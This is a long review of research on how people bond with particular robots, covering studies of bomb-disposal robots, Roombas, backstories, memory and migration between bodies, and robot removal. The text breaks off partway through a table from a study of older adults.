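The best-known evidence that people want one particular machine comes from bomb-disposal robots, which were not designed as companions. In research completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter of the University of Washington interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal operators, who drive the robots by remote control to keep people away from explosives. The operators were clear that the robots were tools, but some named them, and some described anger or sadness when one was destroyed.

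Sadness over a destroyed robot does not prove a bond with that particular robot, because its destruction is also a loss of expensive equipment and a reminder of what the explosion could have done to a person. The interviews do show that people can treat a machine as a tool and still care what happens to it. In other work cited by You and Robert, soldiers became attached to robots once they felt the robots were part of their military unit.

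In 2007, Ja-Young Sung and colleagues studied owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and found that some had named theirs and rearranged their homes to make its work easier. Some owners of broken Roombas have reportedly turned down a new machine and asked for their own to be repaired. This is a clear case of selectivity, since the new one would presumably have cleaned at least as well.

These reports are anecdotes and do not show how many owners accepted the replacement. Someone might also ask for a repair because it seems less wasteful, or because they suspect that the replacement is somebody else's returned machine. The preference for repair would be evidence of a bond only if owners kept it when offered a new robot that was free, immediately available and known to work. Owners of the original Aibo went to greater lengths to have their dogs repaired, but by then Sony no longer sold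 new ones, so many owners had no equivalent replacement to refuse.

### Robots as part of their owners

Some of Carpenter's operators described their robot as an extension of themselves. They said they could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved, and they were frustrated when their own robot broke down, partly because this reflected badly on them. An operator can feel this way about a machine with no character. Losing it would be more like losing a trusted instrument than a friend.

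You and Robert tested this idea in an experiment with 57 teams, each with two people and two identical Lego robots. The first person steered one robot around obstacles to carry five small water bottles to a halfway point, and the second person used the other robot to take them to the finish.

Before the task, half the participants built their robot's head and attached it to the body, which took eight and a half minutes on average. This was meant to make the robot feel like part of themselves. The researchers called it "robot identification", but the robots did not gain a name, a personality or a story. Separately, about half the teams chose a team name, put on basketball jerseys and dressed their robots in baby clothes with the university's name on them. Some teams did both activities and some did neither.

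Participants then rated statements such as "This robot is dear to me" from 1 to 5. Building the head and having a team identity each raised attachment, with standardised effects of 0.31 and 0.43 respectively. Combining them did not produce a significant extra gain. Average attachment across all teams was 2.82, slightly below the middle of the scale, so participants felt modest attachment to a robot they had used for about half an hour.

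The result for building fits Belk's theory. People who had built the head were more likely to say that the robot was part of how they would describe themselves, although the average on this scale rose only from 2.74 to 3.08. The team result is harder to interpret because baby clothes may make a robot look cute as well as marking it as a member of the team. Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, note that cuteness in infants is thought to prompt adults to care for them, and a small robot in a romper suit might prompt the same response.

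You and Robert also found that more attached teams delivered the bottles faster and were keener to stay together. They conclude that attachment improves performance, but the experiment does not establish this. Participants learned their time before they answered the questions about attachment, so they may have grown fonder of a robot because it had just done well. Building the head raised attachment, but teams that built it were no faster on average.

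Mitchell and Jeon cite this experiment to support giving robots distinct identities and personalities. It is better evidence for letting owners put work into a robot by assembling or decorating it. The experiment did not test whether that makes a robot irreplaceable, because its rules forbade participants to trade robots. In a later article for managers, *People work better with robots when they see them as teammates*, You warns that a team too attached to its robot might feel a loss when the robot goes and do worse with other robots. That would be a sign of selectivity, but so far it is only a prediction.

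### The swap test

A more direct way to find out what an owner is attached to would be to offer a choice of replacements. Suppose that someone has lived with a companion robot for two years. It has learned their routines and can refer to things they did together. A researcher offers them four robots that look and work the same:

1. the original, with its history
2. the original, wiped to its factory settings
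3. a duplicate that has been given the original's history
4. a duplicate without it

The history here means the stored record, including anything the robot has learned about its owner. The researcher would tell the owner exactly what each robot was and ask them to rank all four, because a first choice reveals little. Almost anyone would pick the original with its history, if only to avoid trouble. The rest of the ranking separates the possible objects of the bond:

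| The owner's preference | What the bond seems to depend on |
|---|---|
| No preference among the four | The factory character, or persona, which all four share |
| Either robot with the history, whichever body it is in | The past, as the robot has stored it |
| Either robot with the original body, wiped or not | The particular object |
| Only the original with its history | The body and the stored past together |

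The most informative comparison is between the wiped original and the duplicate with the history. An owner who chooses the duplicate values what the robot knows and how it behaves more than the body they have been holding. An owner who chooses the wiped original gets a robot that no longer recognises them, but they may value more than its plastic and fur. Mitchell and Jeon cite Belk's view that objects can become stores of personal history, and a doll whose memory has been wiped is still the one that sat by its owner's bed through an illness. In that case the owner also values the past, through their own memory of the object.

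Philosophers disagree about what makes a person the same over time, and their theories roughly match the choices an owner might make between the original robot with its memory wiped and a duplicate with the original's history. Alonso (2023), in *Can Robots have Personal Identity?*, distinguishes three kinds of theory. Psychological theories require a connection between a person's mental states, usually through memory, which favours the duplicate. Bodily theories identify a person with their living body and, if extended to machines, favour the wiped original. In narrative theories, people construct an identity together with those around them, and both body and memory matter. Alonso notes that most people are usually thought to hold the psychological view. If they apply it to robots, most owners should prefer the duplicate.

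An owner might accept that a duplicate is a different robot and still be content to take it home. Derek Parfit, whom Alonso discusses, argued that even for people, psychological connections are what matters, not identity. A careful test would therefore ask owners both which robot is the same one and which they would keep.

The four robots would separate persona from past only if the persona survives wiping. Hyodol's basic character would, because it comes from the factory. But the makers of the Familiar want it to develop a personality in each household, and wiping would remove that personality along with the memories. Testing such a robot would require a fifth version, a duplicate that has the original's learned behavior but no record of what happened. Researchers would also have to match wear and battery life, or owners might choose the newer body for practical reasons. People often prefer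 things simply because they own them, so it would help to offer the same choice with a phone as a comparison.

No controlled study appears to have run this test with owners and their robots. None of the 30 experiments and field studies that Mitchell and Jeon reviewed offered such a choice. When a Pibo broke down in a family's home, Lym and colleagues replaced it with another unit so that the child could finish the four days. But their study was designed to measure satisfaction with the service, not whether a child believed the second Pibo was the same robot as the first.

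The closest experiment concerns trust. In *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory* (2024), Bejarano and Williams showed 189 online participants a video of two flying robots, one purple and one yellow, each with its own name and voice. The purple robot flew off, and participants then heard that it had either discovered an air leak or caused one. In some versions the yellow robot reported this in its own voice, while in others the purple robot's voice spoke from the yellow body, as if it had moved there.

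Participants rated the bodies and the named identities separately. When the purple robot had caused the leak, they lost more trust in its identity than in its body. They also lost trust in the yellow body that delivered the news, whichever voice it used. This suggests that people can blame a persona more than its body. But asking for separate ratings may have prompted participants to make a distinction they would not otherwise have made. They had also seen the robots only in a short video, and people can trust a robot to do its job without preferring it to a copy.

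## Narrative: backstories and shared histories

An owner may value a robot partly for the story of where that particular machine has been. Even a perfect duplicate would lack this history, because it was not in the house when the events in the original's memory happened. Stories can also affect people who don't own the robot. In experiments, a few sentences about a robot's past or feelings have changed how strangers responded to it within minutes.

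### Three kinds of story

Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, use "backstory" for any story told by or about a robot, including its origins, hobbies and limitations. Such stories differ in who supplies them:

- The maker's story comes from a company or a researcher. The "Earth doctor" video about Pibo is an example.
- The robot's own account is what it says about itself in conversation, for instance that it has had a hard day. A programmer or a language model produces the words, but the user hears them from the robot.
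- The owner's story grows out of living with the robot. It might include the time the robot fell off the table or startled a visitor.

A company can copy the maker's story about a robot, or the robot's account of itself, to every unit it sells. Only the owner's story is about a single machine, so it is the most likely of the three to make a robot irreplaceable. It is also the hardest to study because it takes months to develop, whereas a researcher can hand someone a printed backstory in a minute.

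### Hesitating to strike a robot

The best-known experiment on backstories, in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), tested whether a story would make people hesitate when they had to hit a small robot with a mallet. The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a cheap toy that looks like an insect. The 101 participants first watched it either move around or lie still. Some then read a short text about it, while others read nothing. There were six conditions, with 16 to 18 people in each.

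One text was personal and introduced the robot as Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of red, and who had been excited since playing with some other bugs the week before. The other gave a plain history of "this object", which had been around the laboratory for a few months, had got out of the building the previous week and had behaved oddly ever since. The experimenter then handed the participant the mallet and said to strike "Frank" or "the object".

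The researchers timed the gap between the instruction and the blow, and scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation measured. People hesitated for an average of 3.53 seconds without a story, 5.44 seconds with the personal story and 6.06 seconds with the plain history. The two stories did not differ significantly from each other. People hesitated significantly longer with either story than without one, but the results only just reached significance, and did so on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

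The effect was much clearer when the researchers combined the two stories and separated the robots that moved from those that did not:

| | Mean hesitation with a story | Mean hesitation without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lying still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Robot moving | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

Only the difference for the still robot was significant. Darling and colleagues had expected movement to increase hesitation too, but it did not. They suggest that some participants disliked the insect-like scuttling, or that the stories led people to expect more than a simple toy could do.

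People with more empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, also hesitated longer. Participants who scored in the upper half on a questionnaire measuring it hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and those in the lower half for 3.55. Among people who saw a still robot, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation in those who had read a story (0.37) but not in those who had read nothing (−0.12). This difference is the best evidence that the stories worked through sympathy. If people had paused only because the robot seemed valuable, the more compassionate among them would have had no particular reason to pause longer. One participant reported sympathizing with Frank because they too had been at the lab for a few months.

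The experiment does not show which part of a story matters. Both texts contained a history, since Frank's story also included how long he had lived in the laboratory and what had happened to him the week before. The plain history ended with a small mystery, which may have made people wonder what was wrong with the object before they hit it. The comparison group read nothing, so even a dull text about the toy's battery might have slowed people down.

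Hesitation is even weaker evidence of attachment. The participants had known the robot for a few minutes, and someone might be equally reluctant to hit a stranger's dog. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, distinguishes attachment from empathy. People become attached to a bicycle or a wedding ring because of their history with it, without feeling empathy for it, but they can feel empathy for a robot they have never owned. The mallet experiment measured this kind of empathy. An owner may have both feelings about the same robot, but one does not establish the other. Each participant received a Hexbug as payment, so the researchers could have tested selectivity by offering a choice between Frank and a new Hexbug before anyone picked up the mallet.

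### Robots that disclose feelings and weaknesses

Admitting a weakness can help people become friends, and Kory-Westlund and Breazeal tested whether it would also help a robot get on with children. Their robot, Tega, is red and fluffy with blue stripes and a phone screen for a face. The analysis covered 86 children aged 3 to 8, who each spent about 20 minutes talking and telling stories with it. An experimenter told some of the children beforehand that Tega's ears were hidden under its fur and did not always work well. Tega then told these children that it tried hard but sometimes misheard, and that it needed help and practice. Separately, the researchers varied whether the robot matched its voice and manner to the child's.

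Children who had heard the backstory were more willing to be "good friends with a robot who can't hear well". However, the experimenter had also asked them to be understanding if Tega needed something repeated, so some may have given the answer they thought the adults wanted. The researchers report no effect of the backstory on how close the children felt to Tega. According to the abstract, children who had both the backstory and the matched voice were more likely to comply with one of the robot's requests, but in the results this was only a trend. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they gave Tega a favourite sticker or agreed to discuss an extra picture with it.

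Children rated how close they felt to various people and things by pointing to pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. On average, they rated Tega as less close than their best friend, but not significantly less close than a parent. They had spent only 20 minutes with Tega, so this can hardly mean that it was as important to them as their mother or father.

In an earlier experiment, *Tell Me More* (Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues, 2016), a robot disclosed feelings instead of a physical weakness. Sixty-one high-school students built a simple electronic circuit with a box-shaped robot tutor. In one version, the robot said that its day had been "a little rough" because someone had reset its memory, that it worried about running out of memory, and finally that it got lonely and did not have many friends. In the other version, it stated facts, such as when its memory had been cleared.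 The researchers also varied whether the robot's face, lights and arms moved.

Students who heard the emotional remarks rated the robot higher for companionship, at 5.51 against 4.87 on a seven-point scale. This score included ratings of how warm, kind and cuddly the robot was. Trust was also higher, at 6.1 against 5.4, but this result is doubtful because scores on the original ten trust questions did not differ significantly. The researchers kept only three of those questions after finding that most had drawn uniformly high answers. Their conclusion that trust explains why the emotional robot seemed better company depends on the same three questions.

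The robot's disclosures may have encouraged students to confide in return. In the transcripts, 16 students said something personal and emotional to the robot that disclosed feelings, compared with nine for the factual one. One student answered the remark about loneliness by admitting that they too had few friends. But students' ratings of how much they had revealed did not differ between the two versions, and some gave the emotional robot curt replies. Martelaro and colleagues think these students may have found its confessions unbelievable, or too intimate for a first meeting.

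Both experiments lasted a single session, so the disclosures may have worked mainly because they were surprising. A robot that says every evening that it is lonely could become tiresome. Longer stories with new episodes might keep people interested better. In 2005, Gockley and colleagues gave a robot receptionist a scripted life story that visitors could follow over a long deployment, and Kory-Westlund and Breazeal report that this increased engagement.

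People wrote all of these stories in advance, and human operators controlled both Tega and the tutor. A robot with a language model can invent a past as it talks and fit it to what its owner has just said. If the owner mentions a difficult sister, the robot could make up a difficult sister too. This might lead the owner to confide more than a fixed script would. The robot could also contradict itself from one week to the next, which would weaken its character. Single sessions with scripted robots cannot show which effect would be stronger over months of use.

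Invented feelings may also wrongfully deceive users. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal gave the robot Tega a backstory that included poor hearing, partly because many social robots do have trouble recognising speech. They acknowledge that Tega's professed interest in stories was deceptive, since robots do not have interests.

### Bonds as a knowing fiction

People who feel sorry for Frank know that he is a toy. One explanation is that they respond to him as readers and theatregoers respond to a character they know is made up.

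Clark and Fischer (2023) develop this idea in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* by comparing a robot to a statue. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue of a man, and the biblical David about to fight Goliath, and a viewer can talk about any of the three. On their account, an Aibo is likewise a machine with a battery, a model of a dog, and the dog that its owner plays with. A statue or a novel has people imagine another time and place, whereas a robot, like a hand puppet, brings its character into the room, so people can talk to it. They play along with the character while remaining aware of the machine.

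This account explains how people can switch so quickly between the two. In one recorded exchange, a serving robot called Smooth offered a woman a glass of water and said "Cheers!" She raised her glass and answered in English, then talked to her companions in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude to a human waiter. Owners of the early Aibo did something similar in online discussions that researchers analysed in 2003. They called their robot a pal or a member of the family, yet 75% of the postings also used words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

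It also explains why some people refuse to join in. According to Clark and Fischer, 97% of the children and teenagers in the 2012 Robovie experiment returned the robot's greeting. In later studies, 78% of people in a concert hall responded to Smooth, and only 40% of laboratory participants responded to a talking wheelchair. If social responses to machines were automatic, as Nass and Reeves held, these rates should vary less. But people also ignore greetings from human strangers, so the fact that some people don't answer a robot does not prove that those who do are pretending.

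Sweeney gives the user a larger part in creating the fiction. A novelist largely decides what a character is like, but a robot's maker supplies only a starting point, such as Paro's fur and cries, and the user imagines the rest, as a child does with a teddy bear. In a later book, *Social Robots* (2023), Sweeney calls emotional attachment to robots a natural continuation of our relationship to fiction.

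Some older people describe robot pets in similar terms. Lazar, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking the Design of Robotic Pets for Older Adults*, ran focus groups with 41 people aged 61 to 92 and passed around six toy robots. Participants hugged the softer ones and talked to them, and one asked a toy seal whether they could be friends. The researchers concluded that taking comfort from a robotic pet requires "giving in to the fiction", and that this is the older person's choice. The participants had not lived with the robots, so they mostly described what they expected.

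The fiction account also helps answer the charge that people who love robot pets are sentimental, meaning that they waste real feeling on something that does not merit it. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, appeals to the paradox of fiction, which is that people weep for characters they know to be imaginary, although it seems impossible to pity someone who does not exist. If such tears can be genuine and appropriate, affection for a robot seal need not be sentimental either. Rodogno still worries that widespread use of substitute companions could displace valuable ways of living that help define who people are.

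### Objections to the fiction account

Dozens of researchers responded to Clark and Fischer in the same journal, and Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls their view controversial. Some critics think that people put robots in a category of their own, neither object nor character. Both sides can point to the 2012 Robovie study, in which 60% of participants said that the robot had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. On Clark and Fischer's view, participants attributed the feelings to the character and thought of the machine when asked about selling it. The critics can point to the 38% who would not say either way whether Robovie was alive, and to participants who described it as in between. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking about the machine and the character separately, which should remove much of the uncertainty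 if Clark and Fischer are right.

Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, objects that social robots blur the line between the character and the prop. Hyodol really does remind its owner to take her medicine, whereas an actor playing a doctor cannot treat a patient. Clark and Fischer accept that characters in the room can do real things, such as a robot kicking a real ball. "Fiction" therefore describes life with a robot less completely than it describes a play.

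In the Japanese philosophy paper *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, 草野 rejects the claim that people actually engage in make-believe with robots, but suggests there may be aesthetic reasons to regard robots as fictions. It is hardest to tell whether young children, people with dementia and grieving owners are pretending.

Children use dolls as pretend characters by the age of two, so they can play with a robot, but knowing that it is play is harder. Clark and Fischer cite research in which children did not separate fictional worlds as adults do until they were seven or older, and they regard what children understand about robots at each age as an open question. This matters for the Tega experiment, in which an adult told children as young as three, as a matter of fact, that the robot's ears did not work very well. Nobody invited the children to pretend, and they had little reason to take the statement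 as a story.

Dementia can undermine the account in a different way. Taking part in a fiction means keeping both the character and the machine in mind, and a person who believes that Paro is a living seal is mistaken rather than pretending. Care staff also decide how to introduce the robot, so they may be choosing the fiction for the person. An observer cannot easily tell whether someone is pretending or mistaken. Lazar and colleagues recount how the sociologist Sherry Turkle watched a woman in a nursing home talk to Paro after her child had died. Turkle was disturbed because she thought that vulnerable people mistake pretend empathy for real empathy. The woman may have believed that Paro understood her, or she may have found it easier to talk to something that did not understand her.

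People are also sad when a fictional character dies, so grief for a robot does not by itself refute the fiction account. In a 1994 study that Clark and Fischer describe, about a fifth of 150 students cried at a five-minute film clip about a mother who had lost her daughter. But they were crying at an event in the story, whereas a robot usually stops working because of something outside its story, such as a worn-out motor or a bankrupt company. A maker can still write an ending into the story, as Moxie's did in a farewell letter set in the robot's fictional world.

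Knowing how the machine works does not prevent this kind of loss. Cynthia Breazeal, who worked on both the mallet experiment and the Tega study, had earlier built a robot called Kismet. Sweeney quotes her as feeling "a sharp sense of loss" when the project ended and she parted from Kismet. As its builder, she almost certainly understood what Kismet was, though she was also leaving behind years of her own work.

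Grief that lasts for months is harder to explain as a response to a character alone, because another machine could play the same character, as a new actor can take over Hamlet. An owner's story contains facts as well as inventions. Hyodol did not miss its owner while she was out, but it greeted her at the door every day, and she talked to it when she came in. Even if she stops pretending that the doll loved her, she has still lost that routine.

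## Continuity: time, memory and moving to a new body

An owner whose robot doll has greeted her at the door for two years has built habits around it. The doll may have stored things she told it, and its body has stayed the same. Any of these, or the length of time itself, could give her a sense of continuity, in which the robot seems to be the same one as before. In ordinary use they occur together, so her fondness for the doll does not show which of them matters. The most useful evidence comes from robots that have some of them without the others, such as one that stays for weeks but stores nothing, or one that keeps its memory but changes its body.

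### Why rising scores do not prove that time is the cause

Mitchell and Jeon reviewed 30 studies, 12 of which link more time with a robot to a stronger bond, and concluded that prolonged interaction "consistently enhances" attachment. But just over half of the 30 finished within a day, too soon to show how a bond develops. One of the longer studies, from 2023, had 14 children aged 6 to 12 meet the small humanoid RoBoHoN on several days. They chatted with it, listened to its stories and watched it dance, and their rapport with it improved. Time may have caused the improvement, but the children may also have grown less shy in a strange laboratory, learned to speak so that the robot could recognise their words, or enjoyed the dancing.

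A control group helps because most of these other changes would affect both groups equally. Giving a robot to only half the participants would test the effect of having one. To test the effect of time with a particular robot, researchers could let half the owners keep theirs for six months and give the other half a new unit of the same model every month. Both groups would spend equally long with a robot, but only the first would spend more than a month with the same one.

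The crew of the simulated Mars mission grew closer to only one of their two versions of Pleo, so time alone does not guarantee a stronger bond, and what the robot does during that time must matter too.

Some studies record what people do as well as how they rate the robot. *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* reports a 2023 experiment in which people talked online with the humanoid robot Pepper ten times over five weeks. They disclosed more about themselves over time, and came to see the robot as more social and competent. This is better evidence than ratings alone, but the ten sessions also gave people practice in talking about themselves, so they might have opened up just as much to a different Pepper each time.

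People who leave a long study early also distort its results. Suppose ten people begin a six-month trial. Five rate their bond with the robot at 4 out of 5 and five rate it at 2, so the average is 3. If the five who gave the lower rating send the robot back, the average rises to 4, although nobody has grown fonder of it. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each person's last score with their first. They would still know little about those who left, and people whose fondness is growing are probably the most likely to stay. In *SnuggleBot the Companion*, seven people had a robot at home for at least seven weeks and could keep it for up to six months. Anyone who kept it longer probably had some reason to want it, so results from the longest stays are likely to be the most favourable.

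The number of months someone has used a robot is also a poor measure of how much contact they have had with it. *A Study on Factors Affecting the Continuance Usage Intention of Social Robots* (Yang, Cho and Kim, 2025) surveyed 285 users of MOCCA, a talking robot that can refer back to earlier conversations. About a fifth had used it for more than a year, but about a fifth used it less than once a month, and only 2.5% used it almost every day. Someone who uses a robot once a month uses it 12 times in a year, which a daily user does in less than two weeks.

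### A cube that shared its hosts' lives

In *Bonding with a Couchsurfing Robot*, Mollen, van der Putten and Darling (2023) propose that people bond with a robot by sharing time, places and experiences with it, even if it hardly looks or behaves like a living thing. They call this a "common locus". To explore this idea, they built BlockBot, the wooden cube whose smiley face could only wake and sleep. A plaque on the back said that the cube wanted to make friends and see the world, and asked each host to pass it on to a friend afterwards. The plaque also gave a phone number where hosts could tell the cube's "parents" how it was doing.

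In the summer of 2020, the researchers released four cubes in the Netherlands. The first passed among several hosts over six weeks. By October, 14 hosts had sent messages or pictures. Of these, 71% had named their cube or written to the researchers in its voice. Over half credited it with something like a mind, for instance by saying it had enjoyed a barbecue. Hosts took their cubes to a building site, into the woods and to bed. Some felt guilty about not looking after the cube or loving it as much as they would have liked.

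The cube had no sensors and stored nothing about anyone. People can therefore name a robot and make it part of their lives even if it has no memory of them, because they can do all the remembering themselves.

Shared activities may have contributed. Among hosts who took their cube outside, 75% named it, compared with 28.5% of those who did not. With so few hosts, this is a difference of only a few people, and Mollen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be more inclined to do both. Hosts may also have taken a cube out because they were already fond of it. A better test would randomly assign hosts to take the cube out or leave it at home.

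The plaque also presented the cube as a character that had "parents" and wanted friends, so hosts who wrote about its feelings may have been playing along. The percentages cover only people willing to write about a cube, because hosts who sent nothing left no data.

Most hosts wrote less over time. One woman who kept her cube for more than two weeks said "Jules" had slowly lost his "magic robot powers" and become part of the interior, like a plant or a lamp. This may be the novelty effect, or Jules may have become too familiar to write about. Messages alone cannot show whether she would have missed him.

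When a cube moved to a new home, the new host sometimes gave the same object a new name and character. Jules became Rust, and Brenda became Boxxie. The researchers had deliberately given hosts no record of a cube's earlier travels, so the new hosts may not have known the old names. Even so, the renaming suggests that a robot's body does not carry its identity from one owner to the next unless somebody also passes on its history.

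### Robots that remember their users

Unlike a cube that cannot speak, a talking robot can reveal that it has forgotten someone, for example by asking its owner every morning whether she has children. Language models do not keep anything between conversations by themselves, so a robot that uses one needs a separate memory.

Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, built such a memory for Kim, a humanoid robot head. The program converts each remark into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that remarks about similar things have similar numbers. When the user speaks, the program looks for stored remarks close in meaning to the new one and gives each a score:

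score = 50 × similarity + strength

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Strength depends on how old the memory is, how often and how recently the program has retrieved it, and how emotional the user seemed at the time. The part that depends on age falls to zero after ten days, and the part that depends on the last retrieval after twenty. Strong emotion can raise the total strength by about 70%. A memory with no emotional charge has a strength of at most 4.5 until the program first retrieves it. A difference of 0.1 in similarity is worth 5 points, so similarity usually determines which memories rank highest, and strength mainly breaks ties. The program then adds the highest-scoring memories to the language model's instructions and tells the model to use them naturally and not to bring up everything at once.

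To test whether this changes how people see the robot, Aschenbrenner and colleagues asked participants for six personal details, including their name, favourite comfort food and dream holiday destination. The researchers entered the answers into Kim's memory by hand and filmed the robot responding to six remarks. A week later, 43 participants, mostly students, each watched two videos. In one, Kim gave generic answers, such as suggesting pizza. In the other, it used the participant's own answers, for example by suggesting ramen to someone who had named it as their comfort food.

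| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Warm | 3.07 | 3.91 |
| Friendly | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Disturbing (average of four items) | 4.22 | 4.23 |

The differences in trustworthiness and warmth were significant, but the others were not. Overall, 27 people preferred the robot with memory and 16 preferred the one without, a difference that could be due to chance. People may find a robot warmer because it remembers them without having a strong preference for it.

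The participants never spoke to Kim, so the study tested first impressions. Kim had a list of preferences rather than episodic memory in the usual sense, which means remembering particular events and when they happened. The researchers acknowledge that any method of inserting personal details might have worked as well. The lack of extra discomfort is reassuring only for harmless details, since people might react very differently to a robot that mentioned its owner's illness in front of a visitor.

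Memory may also help over several meetings. Aschenbrenner and colleagues describe an experiment from the early 2010s by Kasap and Magnenat-Thalmann, in which a robotic head tutored people over several sessions, with or without a memory of earlier ones. The robot with memory had more social presence, and people were more engaged in the task. The dialogue followed fixed scripts. These results also don't show whether people would have objected to a different tutor with the same memory of earlier sessions.

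Surveys of people who already own a robot with memory are less informative. In the MOCCA study, Yang and colleagues found that users who felt closer to the robot also trusted it more and felt better understood by it. Every MOCCA has a memory, so the study had no comparison with a robot that forgets. The measures also overlap, since someone who agrees that they feel "emotionally close" to MOCCA will probably also agree that it understands them.

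Memory therefore makes a talking robot seem warmer and more socially present, but none of these studies tested whether it makes a particular robot irreplaceable. A copy with the same database would have the same memories, and only something like the swap test could show whether the owner would accept the copy as a replacement.

### How a robot moves to a new body

If a robot's memory is what matters, its owner need not lose it when its motors wear out. Migration means moving a robot's memory and personality into another body or device. In principle it works like this:

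1. The system gathers what it will carry over. For Kim, this would be the database of memories and the written instructions that define its character as an ironic, friendly android.
2. It copies this material to the new body, along with the voice if the new hardware can reproduce it.
3. It adapts the robot's behaviour to what the new body can do. A robot that used to roll up to its owner cannot do so from a phone. Shape, weight and feel change too.
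4. It stops the character in the old body and starts it in the new one.
5. It signals to the user what has happened.

The fourth step is what turns copying into moving. If the old body keeps running, there are two robots with the same past.

*Robot Continuity across Embodiments*, a 2025 review by Laity, Holthaus and Haring, distinguishes identity signals from migration signals. Identity signals, such as a voice or a way of moving, help the user recognise who is in a body. Migration signals, such as a sound or a light, show that a move is under way. Users need both, because a familiar voice from an unfamiliar machine could otherwise be an imitation.

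Early experiments show how easily people miss these signals. In a 2011 study, a device displayed the first initial of the robot's owner to show which character it contained, but only 11 of 36 participants understood this. A 2009 study compared a progress bar, flashing lights and a face that slid off one robot's screen and onto another's. New users understood the moving face best and tended to think the other signals meant that the two robots were communicating.

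Timing also matters. In a 2012 study of robotic pets, children saw two separate animals if both bodies were active at once, while a pause between them helped the children see one animal that had moved. In a related 2014 experiment, an artificial pet dinosaur stopped in one body and started in another without explanation. Afterwards, 43% of the children thought they had seen one dinosaur and 40% thought they had seen two.

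Laity and colleagues conclude that behaviour and sound are the most effective identity signals. A 2011 study offers some support, since participants could pick out their own robot in a video of identical bodies by its behaviour alone. But Laity and colleagues also note that nobody has systematically compared the different kinds of signal, so the ranking is more of an informed guess. They propose a framework to fill this gap. One part would develop and test signals, another would specify which memories and behaviours must carry over, and a third would measure users' trust, mental effort and acceptance. Nobody has tested the framework yet.

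The most direct test of whether memory preserves identity across bodies is *Do i remember you?* (Aylett, Kriegel and colleagues, 2013), which used a virtual character rather than a physical robot. The character moved from a screen to a mobile phone to go with 45 people on a treasure hunt. The three conditions, with 15 people each, differed in whether the character's memory of their interaction moved too. Memory affected how competent participants thought the character was, but had no significant effect on whether they saw it as the same character on both devices.

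Memory may still matter to identity despite this result. Aylett and colleagues describe participants' sense of a consistent identity as strong, so most people may have assumed that the character was the same whether or not it remembered them. Groups of 15 may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect. A treasure hunt gives a character little to remember, and people would find it harder to overlook a robot forgetting two years of evenings together. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that transferring a database will be enough to preserve a robot's identity. Laity and colleagues give memory-based interactions as an example of an effective identity signal, but do not list this experiment among their evidence.

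### What people might mean by "the same robot"

In the 1690s, the English philosopher John Locke argued that a person stays the same for as long as their consciousness extends back, through memory, to their earlier thoughts and actions. He held that if a prince's mind entered a cobbler's body with all its memories, the resulting person would be the prince, whereas on the rival view that identity depends on the body, that person would still be the cobbler.

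An owner may care whether her robot remembers her, which neither view quite captures. Locke was concerned with what someone remembers of their own past, and an owner is less likely to notice that in a robot. A migration could preserve the robot's character, its skills and almost all its stored data, and lose only the file about its owner. Its maker might then call the move a success, while she would find that her robot no longer knew her. An engineer can also load the same memories into two robot bodies at once, a problem that Locke's prince does not raise. Both robots would remember the owner equally well, and she would have to decide whether either, or both, was the robot she had known.

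A robot's body can also change gradually. For *Robots that Evolve with Us* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues asked 23 people to design a robot that would accompany them from childhood to old age. Fifteen were aged 21 to 32 and eight were aged 66 to 81. They chose from a set of interchangeable heads, arms, upper bodies and bases, and could draw parts of their own. Some replaced nearly everything at each stage of life. Others kept certain parts. A 30-year-old woman, for example, gave her robot the same upper body and base throughout and added a cushion to massage her back in old age. One 66-year-old did not change the design at all.

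Several participants thought that familiar parts would preserve the relationship. One said that seeing the robot would bring back shared memories as long as it kept "some old pieces or old modules". Another compared changing only part of a robot to keeping a family member. A 73-year-old wanted to repair a robot rather than replace it, so that it would "grow old with me, like a friend". These comments fit a version of the bodily view in which a body can have its parts replaced and still survive, as living bodies do, if enough of it stays in place at any one time. They also suggest that a worn part can remind people of the past even if it contains no data.

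However, Chen and colleagues had told participants to imagine the same robot changing over time, so even those who replaced every part had been told it was the same robot. In a 90-minute workshop, the participants also had to imagine decades with a robot that none of them had owned. Researchers could instead study real owners, replacing their robots' worn parts one at a time for some and all at once for others while keeping the memory intact, and then ask whether they still had the same robot. If owners whose robots got all the new parts at once were more likely to say no, that would be evidence that the body matters in its own right.

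## What happens when the robot is taken away or changed

Few owners choose which parts of their robot to keep. The robot breaks, the researchers who lent it collect it, or its maker goes out of business. Distress at an unwanted separation is one of Ainsworth's criteria for a bond, so people's reactions to these losses are useful evidence of what robots mean to them, though they are hard to interpret. Someone who is upset when a robot stops working may miss a companion, but may also be angry about wasted money or unsettled by a change in routine.

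### Thirteen people who gave their robot back

Yamazaki and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, followed 13 people in Japan after removing a robot from their homes. Their average age was 83, and the study focused on people with cognitive decline. Twelve lived alone and one had a private room in a nursing home. Each had kept the small humanoid RoBoHoN for one to four months. It greeted them in the morning, said good night, sang, and talked about topics such as the weather and news.

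Participants rated how well several statements described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well), once when the researchers took the robot away and again two months later:

| Statement | At removal | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| I feel close to RoBoHoN | 4.69 | 4.62 |
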